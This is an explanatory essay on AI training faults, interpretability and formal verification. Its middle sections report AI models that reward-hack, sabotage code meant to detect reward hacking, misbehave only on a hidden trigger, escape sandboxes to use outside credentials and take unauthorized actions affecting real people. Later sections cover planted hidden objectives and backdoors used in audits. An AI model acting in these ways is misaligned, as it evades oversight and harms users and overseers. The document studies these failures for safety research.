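By 2019, OpenAI was training language models on human preferences, a practical attempt to do what Yudkowsky had expected nobody to work on for 30 years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) also reports one of the clearest faults in values on record. People compared samples of a model's writing, and from their choices the researchers built a reward *r* that predicted how much people would like a given text. Training was supposed to maximize

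*r* − *βD*

where *D* measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary writing and *β* sets how much that matters.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, so training in effect maximized −*r* − *βD*. This pushed the model toward fluent text with the lowest possible rating. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

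Yudkowsky's distinction describes this case well. The model's command of language was intact, and nothing in the training process resisted the wrong goal. The human ratings made things worse, because each low rating trained the model to write more of the same. But anyone who read a sample could see the problem at once. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the raters should have had a way to stop the run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt an assembly line. A complete reversal is the easiest fault of this kind to spot. If the sign had been wrong for only a few kinds of text, the researchers might have released the model.

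### Narrow flaws that spread

A small flaw in training can affect seemingly unrelated behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it wished for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

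In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write the same code but showed almost none of the broader misbehavior, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. Another version learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It also gave misaligned answers only then, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

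The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models tested. The training data was also extreme, with thousands of sabotaged answers that no developer would deliberately use to train a product.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) started from a more ordinary flaw. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it, and developers regularly find models doing this in training. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training process that they knew could be cheated on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in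 12% of runs.

The researchers then trained the model further on ordinary conversations, a standard safety measure. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved, much as AECL thought it had fixed the Therac-25.

Another remedy worked better and gave more evidence about the cause. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as often, but its broader misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Together with the security-class comparison, this suggests that models learn how to behave in general more from what a bad act seems to mean than from the act itself. This partial explanation led to a prediction that held up. But the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the descriptions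 of cheating, so the experiment can't show how often flaws spread like this in normal training.

Developers can draw a practical lesson similar to Feynman's. A model that cheats on a few programming tasks may seem to have a small fault, but the number of tasks doesn't limit what else the model has learned.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and its sandbox

Anthropic had to judge a small remaining fault of this kind in November 2026. Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agents can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model behind the worst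 of that summer's hacking incidents.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, by Anthropic researchers O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), describes an evaluation of this behavior that the company now runs before it releases a model. The model gets a routine task in a flawed sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The evaluation has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. No scenario includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it, though some add pressure such as urgency. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so the tests can't affect real systems.

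Anthropic separately counts how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without reasonable grounds to think it is allowed to. The 3.1% appears to be the second of these rates. Unjustified use, the most serious category, fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and then to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models now rarely make unjustified use of what they find, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

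杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the rates fell. Its researchers think training examples and exercises about respecting boundaries probably contributed, as did other factors they haven't identified. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about the AISI hacking incident. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

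Test awareness alone doesn't explain the drop in unjustified use of outside resources very well. In the audit records that cheema discusses, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 35% of cases for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Awareness barely changed between the two models, while such use fell at least sevenfold. This suggests that training made a real difference, but the evidence is weak because the audits were separate from the sandbox tests, and two models can be equally aware of a test and react to it differently.

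There is better evidence about why models try to reach outside the sandbox. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the instructions, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts fell by 68% to 96%, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. Many of the attempts must therefore have come from unclear boundaries, which a developer can correct. The attempts that continue under clear instructions most need explaining.

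Anthropic had seen warning signs before the incidents of the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blames the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on two tendencies of its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and risks. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 then took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This resembles the history of the O-rings, in which people noticed a deviation, wrote it down and carried on. The comparison is limited, because Anthropic did investigate, and the next models behaved much better in its tests.

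Anthropic still rates individual cases by how much harm they did. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have had access to, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. That rating may be fair, but eroded O-rings also did little harm on space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These arguments are less separate than they look, because a known fault whose cause nobody knows is also evidence about faults that nobody has found.

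Anthropic can better justify tolerating the remaining cases when it relies on protections that work without an explanation of the cause. One is an automatic check of each command before it runs, and another is a tool the model can use to report a hole in its sandbox. Together with clear instructions, these reduced unjustified use to zero in five of the models tested and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Like Google's repeated training steps, the command check can catch a problem whatever caused it. But a faulty chip doesn't get better at causing damage, whereas O'Rahilly and Kaviani warn that more capable models find more ways out and can do more serious things once outside. A rate measured on Mythos 5.2 therefore can't be used to put a limit on the harm a more capable successor could do.

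The fault is much smaller in Mythos 5.2 than in Mythos 5, but it is still only partly explained. Anthropic could test whether the exercises on boundaries caused the improvement by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without them. If each of the 1,700 scenarios ran once, a rate of 0.6% to 1.6% would leave about 10 to 27 cases per model, which is few enough to study one at a time.

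## Explaining a trained network at low and high levels

Clear instructions and command checks can reduce how often a model leaves its sandbox, even if nobody knows why it leaves. To find out why, researchers have to look inside the network. They mostly study neurons, features, circuits or directions, and each of these supports a different kind of claim.

### Neurons, features, circuits and directions

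Each neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, for every token in the input. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to a running state that later layers take as input. Researchers usually start by collecting the passages on which a neuron is most active. If these are all about Colorado, the researchers can claim that the neuron responds to Colorado. To claim that the model uses the neuron, they need another experiment, such as switching the neuron off and checking whether answers about Colorado get worse.

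For several years, most researchers thought that explanations of a network shouldn't start with its neurons. The usual reason was that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). One neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

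Researchers therefore turned to features, which they find by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They can then claim that a particular pattern is active and stands for something. But the combination only approximates the layer's activity, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce stays unexplained.

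With a circuit, researchers can claim to know how a model gets from an input to an output, such as from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". This is a stronger claim than naming a feature, but it covers only the kinds of input on which they traced the circuit.

A direction describes the activity of a whole layer. To find one for honesty, researchers can record the layer's activity while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, and take the average difference between the two. They can then measure how far the activity for a new answer lies along this direction, or shift the activity along it to see whether the model becomes more honest. If it does, they can influence the behavior, but they still don't know how the model decides when to be honest.

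### Testing an explanation by swapping states

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Researchers think that one group of its neurons stores *a* + *b* before the network adds *c*. They run the network on (1, 1, 4), for which it would normally answer 6. Partway through, they replace the group's state with its state from another run, in which *a* was 2 and *b* was 3. If they are right, the network adds 4 to 5 instead of 2 and answers 9.

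The value of *c* in the other run matters too. If it was also 4, the network would answer 9 even if the group stored the final total, because 2 + 3 + 4 is 9. If it was 10, each idea about the group predicts a different answer:

| What the group stores | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| *a* | 7 |
| *b* | 8 |
| *a* + *b* | 9 |
| *c* | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 |

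An answer of 9 now rules out the other five ideas. Researchers could not have learned this from ordinary tests, because the network returns the correct sum whichever of the six the group stores.

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an explanation that is right every time as an exact description of the network, and one that is right less often as approximate. In practice, researchers try only a sample of the possible swaps. If 1,000 random swaps all come out as predicted, the explanation could still be wrong for up to 0.3% of swaps of that kind, according to the 3/*n* bound.

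The general condition comes from causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop. The test of a faithful description that Horsman and colleagues gave, *τ*(*G*(*s*)) = *H*(*τ*(*s*)), compares the two levels when nobody interferes. Causal abstraction also requires them to agree when somebody does. Write *i* for a change that researchers force on the network, and *ω*(*i*) for the matching change in the high-level description. Then the condition is

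*τ*(*G*(*s*, *i*)) = *H*(*τ*(*s*), *ω*(*i*))

In the example, *i* overwrites the state of the group and *ω*(*i*) sets *a* + *b* to 5. Running the altered network and translating its output gives 9, the same result as doing the altered sum on paper.

A real network rarely stores a quantity in a separate group of neurons, so researchers commonly look for it using distributed alignment search. They rotate the coordinates that describe a layer's activity, swap some of the new coordinates between two runs, and rotate back. A training program adjusts the rotation until the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. The abstraction map is therefore trained to make the explanation look right.

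### Several explanations can pass the same test

The group of neurons in the adding network might store *a* and *b* separately instead of their sum. Copying the group's whole state would then move both numbers, and the network would answer 9 again. Swapping the whole group can therefore never distinguish these two explanations. Researchers would have to copy only the part that stores *a*, if such a part exists and they can find it.

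Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguities in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation passed. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the swap test on the same network, and the researchers could locate a single algorithm in different places. A richer task might rule out more alternatives, but a larger network also has room for many more, and nobody can list them all.

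The choice of abstraction map makes the problem worse. Sutter and colleagues, who proved that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any algorithm, also found that the kind of map affected where an algorithm appeared to be located in one of their networks. The network had to decide whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. When the researchers allowed only rotations, an algorithm that compares the items within each pair separately fitted the first two layers well and the third much less well, which might suggest that the network had finished the comparisons by the third layer. When they allowed more flexible maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly.

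They then tested language models of different sizes on sentences in which one friend gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The two smallest models could not do the task, yet flexible maps still matched them to an algorithm for doing it. When the maps were restricted to rotations, the match in a larger model improved as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

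The proof doesn't show that anyone can fit any explanation to any network in practice. It needs a map with perfect information about the network, which Sutter and colleagues call extreme overfitting. Researchers may be unable to learn such a map, and it may not work on new inputs. In their experiments, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy whatever map they used, probably because even the flexible maps were too small.

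Restricting maps to rotations is reasonable only if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no language model trained in the usual way on large amounts of text was known to use information stored in any other form. There was a clear exception among small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. However, researchers have mostly used linear tools, which are bad at finding exceptions.

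Readers of a swapping result should therefore check that the researchers limited the map in advance, that they tested it on inputs they had not used to train it, and that the same procedure fails on an untrained network. Even then, another explanation may fit equally well. For many repairs that doesn't matter, because two explanations are equally useful if they agree about every change an engineer might make. It matters for safety if they disagree about untested inputs.

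### A microprocessor as a test of the methods

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's methods on a microprocessor, a system that people already understood. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes experiments on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I and is closely related to the one in Atari's early game console. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

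First they removed each transistor in turn and checked which games still started, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. No transistor in the chip is specific to a game, even if only Donkey Kong needs it. Each does a simple job, for example as part of a full adder, and a game fails without it if the game depends on that job.

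Jonas and Kording also recorded every transistor while the games ran. Some transistors seemed tuned to brightness, because how often they switched varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none has that function. They also averaged the activity over regions of the chip, as an electrode does in the brain, and looked for regions whose activity predicted that of others. When they reduced all the recordings to a few patterns, some corresponded to the chip's clock and to its signals for reading and writing memory. These findings were real, but they did not lead to the description engineers use, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out with registers and an arithmetic unit.

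The study is relevant to neural networks because Jonas and Kording had the same advantages as interpretability researchers. They knew the complete wiring, could record everything, and could repeat an experiment exactly, yet this was not enough to understand the system. Interpretability researchers also still use methods similar to both of theirs when they switch neurons off or collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

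Labels based on too few kinds of input are a known problem in language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott give an example in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers studying BERT, an early language model, found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. With a different collection of sentences, the pattern disappeared, and the neuron responded most strongly to something else.

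State swapping is a better method than those in the microprocessor study. Someone who suspected that a few transistors formed an adder could copy a carry bit from one run into another, predict the wrong sum that should result, and check. But swapping can only test an explanation that someone already has, and the study is mainly a warning about how hard it is to find the right explanation from the data. Language models may be easier to explain than the chip in one respect. A transistor switches in much the same way whatever game is running, but researchers can learn something about what a model is doing from a neuron that is active mainly on passages about Colorado.

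### Starting from the top or from the bottom

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should mostly give up on explaining networks neuron by neuron. In systems with huge numbers of weak interactions, people have usually made progress by studying patterns at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual brain cells.

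They also argue that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

They also point to problems with past work. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a language model with 70 billion weights did one task, and the neurons they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, partly because the autoencoders did worse than a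 simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes directions in a network's activations. They report using it to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and resist attacks. As further support, they say that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior little, which suggests that its overall organization matters more than any one part. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, and the article gives no success rates for it.

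The argument about unusual cases is at least as serious a problem for directions as for circuits, because a single direction for honesty is a very short summary of how a model behaves and must leave out even more than a circuit does. The argument about size assumes that the goal is to explain the whole model at once. But a researcher may only want to know why a model broke out of its sandbox in one run, just as a programmer can trace one wrong answer through a program without describing the whole program.

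The best reply is that low-level work can supply the right high-level concepts, as it does when engineers move from transistors to logic gates. People who start at the top use concepts they already have, which may group things badly. For example, "the model has got worse" accurately described Claude in August 2025 but covered three unrelated faults. However, the weather example favors Hendrycks and Hiscott, because people measured temperature and pressure long before anyone could explain them in terms of molecules. Useful high-level concepts can therefore come first. Nobody knows yet whether a network's own concepts are as easy to measure from outside as the temperature of air.

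Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda expects interpretability to provide a partial understanding that is useful in practice, but no robust guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Current methods describe a network only approximately, and a search for deception may miss it. Testing behavior can't provide the guarantee either, since a capable model might behave well whenever its input looks like a test. Nanda therefore wants to use interpretability as one layer of protection among several. This view is hard to dispute as a description of present methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept nearly all of it and still want to spend less on studying circuits, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how to divide money and people.

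### New evidence about single neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several groups reported that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reconsiders the evidence that had turned the field away from neurons, some of which he had helped to collect. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share. If so, the neuron seemed confusing because researchers were sorting images by object, while the network was sorting them by shape.

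Cammarata blames the rest of the confusion in Inception v1 mostly on poor design and weak tools. At first, researchers could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. After he retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and data, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also describes how neurons come to respond to several things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

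In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from China, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as if they were separate neurons. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But he warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. These choices could easily bias the estimate toward "one job" without his noticing.

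Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire, including Cammarata, did more controlled experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied a model that divides its neurons into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few groups. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in those groups and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

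They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and then tested the descriptions. With a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since few random passages mention a topic as specific as Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that another model had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. They would be unlikely to manage this if they had only read too much into existing examples.

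In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked instead at how neurons affect the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

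Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a tool that translates internal states into words. The J-lens is another abstraction map, with its own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text distorts its readings, and they offer an improved version.

These studies use different definitions. A neuron can respond to many topics and still have one effect, like the neuron for "John", so the 1% figure doesn't confirm the 90% figure. But they suggest similar conclusions, as does earlier work outside both companies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could describe a model's activity with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits. If researchers can work with neurons directly, they needn't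 worry about what a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, left out. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the paper, had predicted in 2013 that the need to debug AI systems would make them more transparent.

However, reading one neuron is much easier than explaining an answer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading descriptions of those 286,000 neurons, at one per second, would take more than three days without a break for a single token. In Goodfire's own model, the share was also higher than 7.8% once inneratom-ai counted a group of always-on neurons that Goodfire had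 left untouched.

Facts are similarly spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. Researchers could therefore read the parts of a remembered fact, but would still have to work out how those parts combine.

Other specialists were cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, who wrote *Causal Abstraction* with Geiger and others, considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's mechanism. This need not contradict the 90%, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can name. A person could name the job of every gate in a processor without knowing what program it was running. Nanda found the work interesting but did not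 think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata himself says that it is not a full solution and that combinations of neurons may still matter a great deal.

The findings weaken one argument against low-level work, that its most natural unit makes no sense. They barely affect the argument about size. If the findings hold up, the main difficulty becomes explaining what hundreds of thousands of parts do together, rather than naming the individual parts.

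### Looking for a planted flaw

One way to test whether access to a model's internals helps is to hide a flaw in the model and ask people to find it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They invented 52 biases that the programs that score answers in training might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They trained a model on documents describing these biases and then trained it to exploit many of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from these programs.

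Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told what to look for. Three of the teams had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not discover the objective.

The result favors internal access, but it is weak evidence about interpretability in particular. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases that the model exploited. A fairer comparison would need more teams, some with only the weights and some with only the data.

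AI agents allow researchers to repeat such an experiment many times. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an agent that could question it, analyze data and use interpretability tools. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that single investigations found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. This model certainly had a flaw, but someone who audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A method that misses a planted objective more than half the time provides little reassurance when it finds nothing.

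Neurons may make such audits more effective. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training. Their models had planted flaws, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors from the weights, without having to guess the trigger. However, it can only reveal what changed, so it would miss a flaw that the model already had before the extra training.

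In routine monitoring, the neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a program trained on labeled examples. They could also steer a model's behavior about as well as methods that need their own training.

Shone and Dunlap studied models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and they usually check the result by asking questions, which the model then gets wrong. When Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons, the knowledge appeared to still be there for most of the methods tested, but something rather like a backdoor kept the model from using it. A developer who looked only at the answers would have released the model believing the knowledge was gone.

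## What a formal proof covers and what it leaves out

Developers who test a model's answers or inspect its neurons examine some cases and infer the rest. A formal proof can cover every case, including inputs nobody would think to try. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system. Engineers still have to check whether that description matches the real system and whether the property they proved is the one they needed.

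### Proof by refinement

Engineers often verify software by refinement. They write an abstract specification of what the system may do, write a detailed implementation, and then prove that the specification allows every step the implementation can take.

Suppose a specification lets an operating system give a free processor to any program that is ready to run. The implementation keeps a queue of ready programs and always picks the one that has waited longest. The specification allows each of these choices, so the implementation refines it. The condition resembles the one for the adder, *τ*(*G*(*s*)) = *H*(*τ*(*s*)), except that the high-level description now offers a set of permitted results instead of a single one:

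*τ*(*G*(*s*)) ∈ *H*(*τ*(*s*))

Engineers prove this in two steps. They show that the implementation's starting state matches the specification's. Then they show that if the two match before a step, they still match after it, whichever step the implementation takes. Together these facts cover runs of any length, so engineers don't have to follow every possible run.

Most of the work is proving invariants, facts that stay true throughout a run. In the example, the queue must never contain a program that has already finished, because the implementation might then pick a program that isn't ready. Engineers have to check that no other part of the operating system can put a finished program in the queue.

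Refinement rules out only the steps that the specification forbids. An operating system that ran the same program whenever it was ready would also refine this specification, even though the other programs might never run. If engineers want every program to get a turn, they have to write that into the specification.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a complete general-purpose kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. They used three descriptions of the kernel: the abstract specification describes what it does in response to each request, the second adds data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C program itself. They proved that the C program refines the second description and that the second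 refines the abstract specification, so the C program also refines the abstract specification.

The proof runs to 200,000 lines, which would fill about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. A program called Isabelle checked every step. The first refinement took eight person-years, about 80% of which went into invariants, and the second took less than three. Tools and libraries took another nine, bringing the total to about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel.

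If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and never follows an invalid pointer. This is true even if other programs attack the kernel, because the proof places no limits on their behavior. Before the second refinement began, students using the kernel and engineers who had started moving it to another type of processor found 16 defects in the C code. The proof revealed 144 more, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for 0.

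Changes to the kernel can take a lot of work to verify. A new request that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of work to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke properties that much of the proof relied on, and it took about a person-year to verify.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. The 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel are outside it, as is the assembly code. The hardware must work as described. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that they are absent or behave correctly. A separate proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes. In 2009 users also had to trust the compiler, but on some processors a tool now checks its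 output for them.

Klein and colleagues anticipate and accept the objection that such a proof only shows that the implementation has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can review it more easily. This reply works well for a kernel, but it depends on the specification being much simpler than the system, which is harder to achieve for AI.

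### Where verified software has failed

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Over three years, researchers fed randomly generated programs to CompCert and ten other C compilers and reported 325 bugs. In CompCert, they found six cases of wrong output from the unverified part that first reads the program. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the target processor. CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, though the next program in the chain rejected it. In the verified part, which optimizes code, they found no wrong translations in about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the part that optimizes code. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the unverified part.

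*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in a thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified code to the network and the disk. One server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when it received only part. Another did not handle duplicate messages, so a duplicate could overwrite new data with old. Two bugs were in specifications and three were in verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could have let incorrect programs pass verification. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many.

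A dispute in 2026 concerned cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software (2026), the company where Kobeissi works, also lists errors in specifications, unproved axioms, and false proofs that went unnoticed because the build system did not check proofs by default.

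Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) rejects that claim. Part of the disagreement may be about whether "verified code" includes the specification.

The table sorts the faults by where they arose.

| Location of the fault | CompCert | Distributed systems | Cryptographic libraries |
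|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | None found | 2 | Several, according to Symbolic Software |
| Assumptions about the surroundings or the mathematics | 2 | 11 | Unproved axioms |
| Unverified code or tools | 6, plus some crashes | 3 | 9 of 13 vulnerabilities; unchecked proofs |
| Verified part | None found | None found in the protocols | Disputed |

The categories overlap, since the 11 bugs in the second row arose where unverified code violated the verified code's assumptions. Testers can use proofs mainly to decide where to look for bugs. The faults in the distributed systems were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code, and Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those edges that detect 13 of the 16 faults.

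### What tools can prove about a neural network

Trained networks usually have no specification, so most tools prove a substitute called local robustness, which means that the network's answer doesn't change within a small region around a given input. For an image *x* and a small number *ε*, the property is:

for every *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*, the network gives *x*′ the same answer as *x*

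A robustness proof covers every image in the region around the original image, which no amount of sampling could do. It doesn't establish that the network classified the original correctly, since a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. It also doesn't cover a new photograph outside that region.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tools in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. One kind, complete methods, finds the exact answer given enough time. Their running time grows quickly because many networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative somewhere in the region, the tool may have to consider both cases. With 100 such neurons there are up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Good tools rule out many combinations at once, but the worst-case running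 time still grows exponentially with the number of these neurons.

Incomplete methods save time by calculating a range for each value. Suppose two neurons hold the same number, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A tool that keeps only the ranges doesn't record that the numbers are equal, so it calculates a range of −2 to 2 for the result. Such a tool never approves a network that violates the property, but it may fail to approve one that satisfies it. The ranges tend to widen with each layer.

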